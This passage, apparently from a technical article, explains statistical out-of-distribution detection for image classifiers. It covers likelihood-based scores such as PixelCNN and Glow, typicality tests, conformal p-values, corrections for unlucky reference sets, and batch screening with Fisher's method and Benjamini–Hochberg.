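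Random noise was easy to detect but lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only five points. The two attacks that were hardest to detect made the ResNet misclassify almost every image. The p-value measures how improbable an image is, and a small, well-chosen change can cause a misclassification without making the image much less probable.

Song and colleagues also used PixelCNN to "purify" images before classification, by moving each colour value, within a small range, towards the most probable one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) later reported in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that attacks adapted to this defence defeated it.

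### Training images as the reference set

The histograms that show the detection result also serve as a goodness-of-fit check on the density model. The p-values of clean test images were almost uniform, which Song and colleagues took as a sign that PixelCNN generalizes well. If the model had memorized its training images, test images would have scored worse than training images, and their p-values would have clustered near zero.

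This check depends on using PixelCNN's training images as the reference set, which undermines the permutation argument. The model's parameters depend on the training images but not on the new image. Swapping the new image with the i-th training image before training would have produced a different model and different likelihoods. So T and Tᵢ need not have the same distribution, even when all the images come from one source.

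Overfitting makes T and the p-value too small for new clean images, which raises the false alarm rate above α. For the Glow model of Nalisnick and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training images averaged 3.386 bits per dimension, and new ones averaged 3.464. The +1 correction cannot offset this effect, because with 50,000 reference images it changes the p-value by at most 0.00002.

The size of the error depends on the gap relative to the spread of the scores. Clean test images score 3.0 on average under PixelCNN, and 1.75% of them score above 4.5. If the scores were normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 0.7. A gap of 0.078, like Glow's, would then raise the false alarm rate of a 5% test to about 6.2% and of a 0.1% test to about 0.14%. A gap of half a bit would raise the rate of the 5% test to about 17%. The near-uniform histogram suggests that PixelCNN's error was small, but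 a histogram can look flat even when the false alarm rate at a strict level is 40% too high.

The detection curves have a similar bias because they use training images as the clean examples. Part of a detector's measured performance then comes from distinguishing training images from new ones. Song and colleagues' curve for clean test images serves as a control, showing how much apparent detection comes from overfitting alone.

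Using the held-out reference set described earlier fixes this problem. It meets the condition in *ConfHit* (2026) that the score be trained independently of the reference data and the new input. For CIFAR-10, one could train on 45,000 of the 50,000 training images and keep 5,000 as the reference set, which still allows p-values as small as 1/5,001. If the model is already trained, half of the 10,000 test images could be the reference set instead. With a held-out set, overfitting may reduce the test's power, but it no longer raises the false alarm rate.

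A looser condition is also enough. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) uses a rule from Marandon and colleagues that lets the score depend on the reference and test inputs, as long as reordering those inputs does not change the score. PixelDefend could meet this condition by adding each new image to the training set and retraining PixelCNN, but that would be far too slow for a detector.

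With a held-out reference set, the histogram can no longer show whether the model generalizes, because clean test images would give uniform p-values under any model, even a very poor one, apart from the effect of ties. To check the model's fit, a tester can rank the likelihoods of real photographs among those of images that PixelCNN generates and see whether the ranks depart from uniformity.

### Foreign images with high likelihoods

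A valid p-value is of little use if the score ranks out-of-distribution images as more typical than in-distribution ones. Song and colleagues noticed part of this problem, writing in their conclusion that PixelCNN "is only sensitive in one direction", because changes that lower an image's likelihood are easier to detect than changes that raise it.

A year later, Nalisnick and colleagues found that PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder, another type of generative model, also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers (the SVHN collection) than to CIFAR-10 photographs when trained on CIFAR-10, as Glow did. Glow trained on FashionMNIST clothing gave handwritten digits an average of 1.833 bits per dimension, against 2.958 for new clothing images. Images of a single flat colour scored lowest, at 0.589 under the CIFAR-10 model. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained models made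 almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers, however, does not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs.

They traced the effect to the variance of the pixel values. House numbers and CIFAR-10 photographs have similar average colours, but house numbers vary less in all three colour channels. For a simplified version of Glow, the difference in average log-likelihood is approximately a weighted sum of the channels' differences in variance. The weights depend on the network's parameters, but they are squares and cannot be negative, so no parameter setting would give the photographs the higher average. Shifting images towards grey, which lowers their variance, raised the likelihoods of both collections.

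Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, use a more general formula from Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. Let P be the familiar distribution, Q the foreign one and M the model. Then

average log-likelihood under P − average log-likelihood under Q = D(Q‖M) − D(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model is from a distribution and is zero when they match. H is entropy, which measures how unpredictable a distribution's samples are. Even if the model is perfect, with D(P‖M) = 0, the foreign images have the higher average likelihood whenever the familiar images' extra entropy, H(P) − H(Q), exceeds D(Q‖M). Better training therefore may not fix the problem.

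The formula also explains PixelDefend's successes. Noise raises an image's entropy, which lowers its likelihood, while a plain foreign image has low entropy. Kim and Yoon showed this by adding noise to house numbers before scoring them with a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. They measured detection by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen foreign image looks more unusual than a randomly chosen familiar one. The AUC for this pair of datasets can be below 0.1 without noise, but it rose to nearly 1 when the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01.

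A PixelCNN can predict images of house numbers well without having learned anything about them. In *Shaken, and Stirred*, Umapathi, Chauhan and colleagues (2022) took a model trained on CIFAR-10 and removed the layers that capture relations between distant parts of an image. This hardly changed the likelihood of house-number images but noticeably lowered the likelihood of CIFAR-10 photographs. The model was predicting each pixel in the house-number images from its neighbours, which is easy when the background is smooth.

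To address this, they compare an image's likelihood with that of a transformed copy. A model trained on faces gave upside-down faces lower likelihoods than upright ones, but turning traffic signs upside down barely changed their likelihoods. The drop in likelihood therefore shows whether the image has large-scale structure that the model learned. This drop, with its sign reversed, could serve as the score in a rank test.

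### Two-sided ranks and typicality

In high dimensions, the most likely outcome can be one that almost never occurs. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 flips is 100 heads. That sequence is about 3.5 billion times as likely as any particular sequence with ten tails, but it occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts because so many sequences contain around ten tails. A one-sided test for low likelihood gives 100 heads the largest possible p-value. A test that also flags likelihoods that are too high would catch it.

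A two-sided rank test computes one p-value for unusually low likelihood and another for unusually high likelihood, then doubles the smaller. Each side has a false alarm rate of at most α/2, so the total is at most α. The smallest possible p-value becomes 2/(n + 1), so a 5% test needs at least 39 reference examples, compared with 19 for a one-sided test.

The two-sided test also has somewhat less power to detect inputs that are unusual in the expected direction. In the earlier example with normal curves, a one-sided 5% test detects 64% of OOD values centred on 2 but almost none of those centred on −2. A two-sided test detects about 52% of each group.

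Song, Song and Ermon (2019), two of whom co-wrote PixelDefend, tested this change on real images in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization*. They ranked images by how far their position among the training images was from the middle. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, trained on CIFAR-10, the AUC for house numbers rose from 0.10 to 0.86. It fell from 0.72 to 0.60 for LSUN, a collection of scenes, and from 0.77 to 0.67 for rotated CIFAR-10 images. For ImageNet photographs it was no better than chance before (0.51) or after (0.49), since neither side of the test helps when foreign and familiar images have nearly the same likelihoods.

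Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, based a similar test on information theory. A distribution's typical set contains the outcomes whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average value, the entropy. For the coin, it consists of the sequences with around ten tails. For a batch of M images, the test statistic is

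| average negative log-likelihood of the batch − entropy of the model |

The typicality test estimates the model's entropy from the training images, using their average, but sets its threshold with held-out images because the model overfits its training set. This avoids PixelDefend's mistake of comparing new images with training images. The training average is only the centre from which the test measures distance, so an error in it can reduce power but does not make the comparison unfair. For a single image, this distance can serve as the score in the +1 formula.

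They instead set the threshold by repeatedly drawing batches from the held-out images and taking the 99th percentile of the statistic. This bootstrap method has no finite-sample guarantee. At a nominal level of 1%, the test flagged 3% to 5% of clean FashionMNIST batches with PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, but 2% or fewer with Glow.

Detection improved quickly with batch size. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all batches of ten. Averaging over a batch reduces the effect of random variation between images, so a small shift in likelihood becomes detectable.

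Averaging over a batch cannot help if the likelihoods do not shift. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the likelihoods of clothing images and NotMNIST letters overlapped almost perfectly, and the test flagged 1% of the letter batches at every size reported, no more than its nominal false alarm rate. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 photographs were closer to the expected average than new faces, so no threshold on this statistic could flag the photographs without also flagging the faces.

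### Likelihood-based detection in 2025 and 2026

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) found that raw likelihood is also unreliable for recordings of brain activity. A perturbation that smoothed the signals raised their likelihood, and the most severely altered recordings scored highest. Recordings with completely flat channels, the EEG equivalent of single-colour images, also had high likelihoods, so a one-sided test that rejects only low likelihoods would pass them.

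Typicality is still used, often with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps* (2025) applied it to single images and reported significant gains in detecting house numbers and single-colour images. *SCOPED* (2025) also tests single inputs, using a threshold set on in-distribution data. *LACToS* (2026), a method for finding anomalous regions within an image, cites earlier findings that typicality works better than likelihood for whole images, especially in high dimensions.

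Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, are more critical of typicality. They describe it as essentially a two-sided threshold on likelihood and found that it keeps some of likelihood's biases. Of the other corrections they discuss, subtracting a measure of image complexity, such as compressed file size, requires a compressor suited to the type of data, and dividing by the likelihood under a second "background" model requires training that model, typically on OOD data. Complexity is an imperfect guide even for images. Umapathi and colleagues found that single-colour images compress to almost the same size, while their log-likelihoods under PixelCNN++ range from about −20,000 to 0, depending on the colour.

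Kim and Yoon keep likelihood as the score but change the input. They use features from a separate pretrained network to compare each image with stored familiar images, and add more noise to less similar images. Unfamiliar images then have higher entropy and lower likelihood, which restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when the model received only the noise, without the image. In that version, all the information about the image comes from the similarity measure, so a user could rank the similarities directly and skip the likelihood.

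Bomatter and colleagues replace likelihood altogether. They use a continuous normalising flow, a model that converts random noise into images by a reversible process, and run it backwards to turn an image into noise. If the model is accurate, a familiar image becomes 3,072 numbers that look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution. They check this with two statistics, one that compares the distribution of the numbers with the normal curve and one that measures correlations between them. Because there are so many numbers, both tests work on a single image.

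The method converts each statistic to its rank among scores from in-distribution calibration images and uses the larger rank as the image's score. It also uses in-distribution images to set the alarm threshold. No flow is perfectly accurate, so even in-distribution images do not become perfect noise, but the calibration images have the same imperfections. According to Bomatter and colleagues, a poorer flow therefore leads to more missed detections but does not affect the false alarm rate.

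## How far a single reference set can mislead

The rank test keeps its false alarm rate at or below α on average over reference sets, but a user normally has only one set. Novello and colleagues measured how much the rate varies between reference sets, using the SVHN photographs of house numbers. The collection includes about 530,000 extra images, which they split into 53 reference sets of 10,000. For each set, they computed p-values for the other 520,000 or so images and recorded the share at or below 0.1. All the images came from the same collection, so this share was the false alarm rate of a 10% test with that reference set.

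The 53 rates varied around 10%. A Beta distribution fitted to them had parameters very close to the theoretical values for reference sets of this size. The theoretical standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, so about 95% of such sets should have rates between 9.4% and 10.6%.

Measuring so small a spread takes a great many test images. *Benchmarking non-conformity score functions in conformal prediction* (2026) explains that the finite reference set determines the true rate, and the finite test set then adds error when that rate is measured. This second error is only about 0.04 points with 520,000 test images, but it would have been about 0.95 points with 1,000, three times the spread that the experiment was meant to detect.

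### The distribution of the false alarm rate

Given a reference set of n scores, the test flags a new input when it scores above the ℓ-th largest of them, where ℓ = ⌊(n + 1)α⌋. With n = 100 and α = 10%, ℓ is 10, so the threshold is the tenth-largest score. The false alarm rate for this reference set, R, is the probability that a new in-distribution input scores above the threshold. If the top reference scores happen to be low, the threshold is low and R is high.

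To find the distribution of R, replace each reference score sᵢ with its exact p-value, uᵢ = P(s(X) ≥ sᵢ). If the score is continuous and the reference examples are independent, the u values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The highest scores have the smallest u values, so the threshold has the ℓ-th smallest, and by definition that value is R:

R = the ℓ-th smallest of n independent uniform numbers.

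R exceeds x when fewer than ℓ of the n numbers are at or below x. Each number has probability x of being at or below x, so

P(R > x) = P( Binomial(n, x) ≤ ℓ − 1 ).

These are the tail probabilities of a Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ) distribution, whose density is proportional to x^(ℓ−1) (1 − x)^(n−ℓ). Its mean is ℓ/(n + 1), the same average false alarm rate found earlier by counting ranks. The formula doesn't depend on the scoring function or the data distribution.

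Vovk (2012) proved the binomial form for prediction sets in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, and Bates and colleagues applied it to outlier tests. The proof also covers tied scores, which can only make a high rate less likely. Unlike the average guarantee, the result requires the reference examples to be independent, not just exchangeable.

For n = 100 and α = 10%, the true false alarm rate exceeds 15% with probability P(Binomial(100, 0.15) ≤ 9), or 5.5%, which is about one reference set in eighteen. The average rate is 9.9%, but 45% of reference sets have a rate above 10%. About 3% have a rate below 5%, so they detect fewer OOD inputs. In the earlier example with normal curves, where OOD values centre on 2, the middle 90% of reference sets have false alarm rates from 5.5% to 15.2% and power from about 66% to 83%.

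With n = 10,000, a rate above 15% is practically impossible, and fewer than one reference set in a thousand has a rate above 11%. The standard deviation of R divided by its mean is approximately

√( (1 − α) / (nα) ),

so the relative spread shrinks like (nα)^(−1/2). The product nα is roughly the number of reference scores above the threshold. A 10% test with 100 examples has about ten of these and a relative spread of 30%. With 10,000 examples it has about a thousand, and the spread is 3%. A 0.1% test with 10,000 examples is back to about ten, so its relative spread is again about 30%.

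| Reference examples | Chosen level | Standard deviation of the true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1.5 times the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.0 points | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 0.95 points | under 0.01% |
| 10,000 | 10% | 0.30 points | under 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.98 points | 22% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.31 points | 7% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.10 points | under 0.01% |

Anyone who implements the test from Novello and colleagues' paper should check the direction of the inequality in equation 3, which defines the +1 p-value. Unusual inputs get high scores in that paper, but the equation counts the reference scores at or below the new one. As printed, it would give p = 1 to an input that outscores the whole reference set. The same inequality is correct in Bates and colleagues' paper, where unusual inputs get low scores. A later formula in Novello and colleagues' paper, which computes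 the p-value from the false positive rate, has the correct direction. The SVHN experiment could not have revealed the error, because the false alarm rate has the same Beta distribution whether ranks are counted from the highest score or the lowest.

### What an average guarantee means for one owner

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each collect 100 scans of their own and run a 10% test on one new, ordinary scan. About 99 of them will get a false alarm, as marginal validity implies. Marginal validity is validity on average over random draws of both the reference set and the new input.

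Now suppose that one hospital uses a single reference set to test 10,000 ordinary scans a year. If its R is 15%, it will get about 1,500 false alarms each year instead of the 1,000 it planned for. Testing more scans brings the observed rate closer to 15%, not to the planned 10%, because R was fixed when the hospital chose the reference set.

The hospital can't tell from its reference scores that it was unlucky. In every set of 100, exactly ten scores are at or above the threshold, whether R is 5% or 15%. The hospital would need fresh in-distribution scans to tell these cases apart, and it could add any it has to the reference set instead.

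Bates and colleagues describe a company that buys an expensive collection of clean data to build a detector. The company learns very little from marginal validity about how the detector will perform with that particular collection. Bates and colleagues accept that a guarantee on average may be enough for someone who runs many independent applications, since good and bad reference sets then balance out. In the terms of *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026), the marginal guarantee controls only the mean of the Beta distribution, while the distribution's tail gives the chance of a bad reference set.

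The problem is worst when data are scarce. Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, discuss models that replace computationally intensive simulations in aircraft design. Engineers want error bounds for each region of the aircraft, but some regions have few simulated data points. The guarantee still holds on average, but the coverage in any one region may be far from that average. They propose a guarantee that applies to the single predictor in use and approaches the standard guarantee as the data grow.

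Reference-conditional validity is a guarantee of this kind. It holds for the reference set in hand, with a stated probability 1 − δ that the set is not one of the bad ones. If the user fixes a single level in advance, Vovk's binomial formula shows how much stricter the cutoff has to be. For a true rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence, the user needs the largest ℓ for which

P( Binomial(n, 0.10) ≤ ℓ − 1 ) ≤ 0.10.

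With 100 reference examples, ℓ is 6, so the test should flag an input only when p is at most 6/101, or 5.9%. With 1,000 examples, the cutoff rises to about 8.8%.

Vovk also gives a simpler bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true rate is at most

α + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 100 examples, a 10% test and 95% confidence, the simple formula gives 22.2%, while the binomial formula gives 15.2%. Vovk calls the simple formula somewhat crude.

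### Raising all the p-values at once

A cutoff for one level is not enough if the user wants to report p-values, compare them with several levels, or pass them to a procedure that picks its threshold after seeing the data. A reference set that works well at the 10% level can still work badly at the 1% level. Bates and colleagues therefore correct every p-value so that the correction holds at all levels at once.

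For a given reference set, let U₍ᵢ₎ be the probability that an in-distribution input gets a p-value of i/(n + 1) or less. By the argument above, U₍₁₎, …, U₍ₙ₎ are n independent uniform numbers sorted from smallest to largest. The repair needs a rising sequence of bounds b₁ ≤ b₂ ≤ … ≤ bₙ such that

P( U₍ᵢ₎ ≤ bᵢ for every i from 1 to n ) ≥ 1 − δ.

It then replaces a p-value of i/(n + 1) with bᵢ and leaves a p-value of 1 unchanged.

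To see why this works, suppose all the bounds hold for a given reference set. Take any level t below 1, and let i be the largest index with bᵢ ≤ t. The corrected p-value is at most t only when the original is at most i/(n + 1), which has probability U₍ᵢ₎ ≤ bᵢ ≤ t. If no bᵢ is at most t, the corrected p-value is never at most t. So the corrected p-values are valid at every level for this reference set, and the same is true for at least a share 1 − δ of reference sets.

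The bounds depend only on n and δ, because the sorted uniform numbers have the same distribution for any data and any score. A user can compute the bounds once and store them in a table.

One choice of bounds comes from a generalization of the Simes inequality, a result about sorted p-values. For a whole number k,

bₙ₊₁₋ᵢ = 1 − [ δ × i(i − 1)…(i − k + 1) / ( n(n − 1)…(n − k + 1) ) ]^(1/k).

Bates and colleagues use k = n/2, which keeps the bounds tight for small p-values and lets them rise to 1 for large ones, which rarely affect a decision. The smallest bound is then

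b₁ = 1 − δ^(2/n) ≈ 2 ln(1/δ) / n.

With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the smallest attainable p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046, and a p-value of 0.025 rises to 0.038. A test at the 1% level needs about 460 reference examples with the same δ, compared with 99 for the uncorrected test.

Some of this increase in the smallest p-value is unavoidable. The chance that the smallest of 1,000 uniform numbers exceeds x is (1 − x)¹⁰⁰⁰, which equals 10% at x = 0.0023. Any correction that holds with 90% confidence must therefore raise the smallest p-value to at least 0.0023. The Simes version raises it to twice that because its guarantee also covers the other levels.

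### Other versions of the correction

The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz–Massart (DKWM) inequality gives another valid sequence by adding a constant margin, √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), to every i/n. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the margin is 0.039, which matters little for a p-value of 0.5 but is 39 times a p-value of 0.001. (Bates and colleagues put the corrected minimum above 0.1 in this example, but their formula gives 0.040.) The smallest of 1,000 uniform numbers typically varies by only about 0.001, so the constant margin is far wider there than necessary.

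A third version uses a limit theorem for large samples, so it is only approximately valid for finite n. Its margin is proportional to √(i(n − i)), which makes it narrow for small p-values and wider in the middle of the range.

| Version | 0.001 becomes | 0.025 becomes | 0.1 becomes | Valid for finite n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simes | 0.0046 | 0.038 | 0.142 | Yes |
| DKWM | 0.040 | 0.064 | 0.139 | Yes |
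| Asymptotic | about 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.128 | Approximately |

The Monte Carlo version combines the Simes and asymptotic versions, taking the lower of their bounds for p-values up to one half. Taking the lower bound makes a violation more likely, so a computer simulates many sets of n uniform numbers and adjusts the asymptotic part until all the bounds hold simultaneously with probability 1 − δ. For n up to 10,000, this takes a few seconds on a personal computer. The result is valid in finite samples, apart from a small simulation error. It is almost identical to the Simes version for the smallest p-values and close to the asymptotic version for larger ones.

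For a single test with a large reference set, the Simes version does worse than the others. With k = n/2, its corrected 5% test is equivalent to an uncorrected test at 3.75% or less, however large n is, while the other versions approach 5% as n grows. Simes does better when a decision depends on the smallest p-values, because its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/n, while the DKWM minimum shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. The Monte Carlo version is therefore a reasonable default, and Bates and colleagues used it for their tests on real data.

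### Experiments with unlucky reference sets

Bates and colleagues simulated 100 users to see how many would get what they call "unlucky" reference sets. Each user had 1,000 training points and 1,000 reference points with 50 features, and 100 test sets of 1,000 points, a tenth of them outliers. Each user flagged points with a standard procedure for large batches, aiming for a false discovery rate (the expected share of in-distribution inputs among those flagged) of 10%.

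With ordinary p-values, the rate averaged over users was within the target, but more than a tenth of users exceeded it across their own 100 test sets, so more testing would not have helped them. With corrected p-values and δ = 0.1, at least 90% of users stayed within the target.

Bates and colleagues repeated the comparison on real datasets, splitting each at random many times. They used up to 2,000 reference examples and a target false discovery rate of 20%. The second and third columns of the table show the false discovery rates that a tenth of the splits reached or exceeded.

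| Dataset | False discovery rate, 90th percentile, ordinary | Same, corrected | Average power, ordinary | Same, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud | 22.8% | 20.2% | 67.9% | 61.1% |
| KDDCup99 (network intrusions) | 23.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% | 68.4% |
| Mammography | 28.6% | 17.0% | 17.6% | 5.9% |
| Digits | 26.6% | 17.3% | 41.7% | 9.6% |
| Shuttle | 22.8% | 19.8% | 98.1% | 98.0% |

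The correction brought the 90th percentile to or very near the target in every row, but the share of detections lost varied much more. The shuttle detector lost almost none, because its outliers scored far above the ordinary examples, while the digits detector lost more than three quarters. Bates and colleagues leave it to users to decide whether the protection is worth the missed outliers.

Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026), in *Beyond Validity*, found an even larger loss of power in simulations with normally distributed scores. Their outliers scored three standard deviations higher than ordinary inputs on average, and the target was a false discovery rate of 10% in batches of 1,000. With 1,000 reference examples, ordinary p-values gave an average power of 55.7%, but 31% of reference sets had a false discovery rate above the target. The Simes correction with δ = 0.1 cut that share to at most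 2%, but power fell to 0.1%.

The collapse comes from the higher minimum p-value. With a minimum of 0.0046, the procedure can flag inputs in a batch of this size only if at least 46 qualify together, compared with 10 for a minimum of 0.001. More reference data solve most of the problem. With 5,000 reference examples, power was 60.8% without the correction and 48.1% with it.

An unlucky reference set can also reduce detections without raising the false alarm rate. In another of Hennhöfer and Preisach's simulations, with 1,000 ordinary reference examples and 2% outliers in each batch, average power was 43%. Power was below 10% for the worst tenth of reference sets and above 70% for the best tenth. The correction does not help the worst sets, because it can only raise p-values.

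### Corrected benchmark figures

Published comparisons of OOD detectors also depend on a finite sample of in-distribution test images. The usual summary, the area under the ROC curve (AUC, or AUROC), depends on the false alarm rate at every threshold. If the in-distribution sample happens to have low scores, the estimated false alarm rates are too low and the detector looks better than it is.

Novello and colleagues apply the correction of Bates and colleagues to these false alarm rates. They replace the observed rate at each threshold with its upper bound and recompute the area under the curve, which they call the conformal AUROC. With probability at least 1 − δ, the corrected curve does not understate the false alarm rate at any threshold. The conformal AUROC is deliberately pessimistic, which suits someone certifying a detector for a safety-critical system. They do not claim that it estimates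 the true AUC better. It accounts for chance variation in the in-distribution sample but not in the OOD sample.

They used the Monte Carlo correction with δ = 0.01 to recompute the results of 18 methods on OpenOOD, a benchmark for image classifiers. "Near" OOD images resemble the training images more than "far" ones do.

| Method and test | AUROC | Conformal AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours (KNN), CIFAR-10, near | 90.70 | 89.69 |
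| KNN, CIFAR-10, far | 93.10 | 92.19 |
| VIM, CIFAR-10, far | 93.14 | 92.25 |
| Top-answer confidence (MSP), CIFAR-100, near | 80.42 | 78.93 |
| ASH, ImageNet-200, far | 94.23 | 93.11 |

Most methods lost one or two points. Novello and colleagues also corrected the false alarm rate at the threshold that detects 95% of OOD images. For KNN on the near-OOD images for CIFAR-10, the correction raised this rate from 34.5% to 36.7% with δ = 0.01, and to 36.3% with δ = 0.05.

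They point out that a new method often takes first place on such benchmarks by a fraction of a point, less than the size of the correction. VIM, for example, beats KNN by 0.04 points on the far images of CIFAR-10. Comparing the margin with the correction shows how imprecise each figure is, but it does not test whether one method beats another. Both methods score the same images, so an easy sample tends to raise both figures, and the difference between them may be more reliable than either figure alone. Here the correction lowers both by about 0.9 points and leaves their order unchanged.

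On ADBench, a collection of anomaly-detection datasets with generally much smaller test sets, the corrections are larger and more varied. With δ = 0.05, many are around 0.1, and the smallest are about 0.03. An AUC of 0.60 may therefore fall to 0.50, the value for random guessing. Novello and colleagues think this supports the view that no anomaly detector is provably better than the rest.

The largest corrections are harder to believe. On the dataset *musk*, the AUC of the clustering method CBLOF drops from 1.00 to 0.22. When the AUC is close to 1, nearly all the anomalies outscore nearly all the normal examples, so the correction mostly applies to observed false alarm rates near zero. The Simes bound raises those rates only slightly, so even with only 300 normal test examples, the AUC should fall by 0.02 or 0.03. On *Lymphography*, a far smaller dataset, the same method drops only from 1.00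 to 0.95. The drop on *musk* therefore probably comes from the way the curve was computed, not from uncertainty about the false alarm rate.

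## Screening many inputs against one reference set

A deployed detector usually tests many inputs against the same reference scores. A bank, for example, may screen a whole day's transactions this way. Each p-value remains valid on its own, but the p-values are not independent, because they share the reference scores. If those scores happen to be low, new inputs rank higher than they should and all their p-values tend to be too small. Reference scores that happen to be high have the opposite effect.

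### The correlation between two p-values

Bates and colleagues measure this dependence with a symmetry argument like the one for a single input. Take n reference examples and two in-distribution inputs, with no tied scores. All orderings of the n + 2 scores are equally likely, and counting them gives

P(both p-values equal j/(n + 1)) = 2 / ((n + 1)(n + 2))

P(the first equals j/(n + 1) and the second k/(n + 1)) = 1 / ((n + 1)(n + 2)), for j ≠ k.

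Equal values are more likely because two inputs with no reference score between them get the same p-value, whichever of them scores higher. The probabilities are the same as if the first p-value were drawn at random and the second were a copy of it with probability 1/(n + 2) and an independent draw otherwise. The correlation between the two p-values is therefore 1/(n + 2), and it stays the same if any non-constant function, such as the logarithm, is applied to both.

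With a single reference example, each p-value is either 1/2 or 1, and the two agree two thirds of the time instead of half. With 1,000 reference examples the correlation is only about 0.001, but it applies to every pair of inputs in the batch. For m in-distribution inputs, the variance of a sum of p-values, or of their logarithms, is

1 + (m − 1)/(n + 2)

times what it would be if the p-values were independent. The variance roughly doubles when the batch is as large as the reference set, and quadruples when the batch is three times as large.

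### Fisher's method raises too many false alarms

Sometimes the user only wants to know whether a batch contains any OOD inputs at all. Fisher's method combines the p-values into one statistic,

S = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₘ),

which is large when many p-values are small. If the p-values are independent and uniform, S has a chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom, so its mean is 2m. A 5% test raises an alarm when S exceeds the 95th percentile of that distribution.

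For 3,000 inputs, the mean is 6,000 and the 95th percentile is about 6,181, which is 1.65 standard deviations above the mean. If all the inputs share 1,000 reference examples, the true standard deviation is twice as large, so 6,181 is only about 0.82 standard deviations above the mean. An in-distribution batch exceeds it 20.5% of the time.

Bates and colleagues prove the general result for large samples. Let γ = m/n be the number of test inputs per reference example, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The average false alarm rate of the 5% test approaches

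1 − Φ( 1.645 / √(1 + γ) ),

and the rate for one particular reference set approaches

1 − Φ( 1.645 + √γ W ),

where W is a standard normal draw that represents the luck of that set. The table applies these formulas to several batch sizes.

| Test inputs per reference example | Average false alarm rate | Rate exceeded by the worst tenth of reference sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.8% | 10.8% |
| 1 | 12.2% | 35.8% |
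| 3 | 20.5% | 71.7% |
| 10 | 31.0% | 99.2% |

At three inputs per reference example, the best tenth of reference sets have a false-alarm rate below 0.01%, so some users almost never get a false alarm while others usually do. As the batch grows, the average false-alarm rate approaches 50%. With a very large batch, the test detects whether the reference scores are too low or too high, and Fisher's method treats overly low reference scores as evidence of OOD inputs.

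The correction rescales the distance between S and its mean. The test raises an alarm when

2m + (S − 2m)/√(1 + γ)

exceeds the usual percentile. In the example, this raises the threshold for S from 6,181 to about 6,363. It might seem simpler to divide S itself by √(1 + γ), but that also halves the mean. S would then have to exceed 12,000, and the test would practically never raise an alarm.

The corrected test has an average false alarm rate of 5% in large samples. Keeping the rate down for a particular reference set requires a larger divisor. In this example, a divisor of 2.35 instead of 2 keeps the rate at or below 5% for 90% of reference sets. The correction hardly matters for small batches. With ten inputs and 1,000 reference examples, the uncorrected rate is about 5.1%.

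### The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure

Fisher's method does not identify which inputs are OOD. Flagging every input with a p-value of at most 5% singles out individual inputs, but most of the flags will be false if OOD inputs are rare. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg proposed a procedure that controls the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution. The share counts as zero when no inputs are flagged.

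The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure (BH) sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ αk/m.

It then flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values, or none if no k qualifies.

Suppose a user compares ten inputs with 99 reference examples and gets these p-values:

0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.05, 0.08, 0.31, 0.48, 0.66, 0.92

For a target FDR of 10%, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and so on up to 0.10. The fifth p-value equals its threshold of 0.05, and all later p-values are above theirs, so BH flags the first five inputs. This includes the third, even though its p-value is above its threshold. Testing each input separately at the 10% level would flag six, and a Bonferroni correction would flag only one.

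The Benjamini-Hochberg (BH) rule divides the number of false alarms expected if every input were in-distribution by the number of inputs flagged, and uses the largest threshold at which this ratio is at most α. For example, if five of ten inputs are flagged at a threshold of 0.05, the expected number of false alarms is 0.5 and the ratio is 10%. Because the ratio falls as more inputs are flagged, a batch with many small p-values gets a more lenient threshold than a batch with few.

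### Why the dependence does not break the procedure

Let R be the number of flagged inputs and let tₖ = αk/m. An in-distribution input i adds to the FDR only when BH flags it, and it then counts as one error among R flags. Its contribution is

Σₖ (1/k) P( pᵢ ≤ tₖ and R = k ).

Because pᵢ is valid, P(pᵢ ≤ tₖ) is at most αk/m. The contribution is therefore at most

(α/m) Σₖ P( R = k | pᵢ ≤ tₖ ).

The condition on pᵢ changes with k, and the shared reference set makes pᵢ dependent on the other p-values and therefore on R. If the condition were the same in every term, these probabilities would sum to 1 and the contribution would be at most α/m.

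A property called positive regression dependence on a subset (PRDS) deals with this. Consider any event that remains true when p-values increase, such as "R is at most 7". PRDS means that, as the p-value of an in-distribution input increases, the probability of every such event stays the same or rises. It follows that

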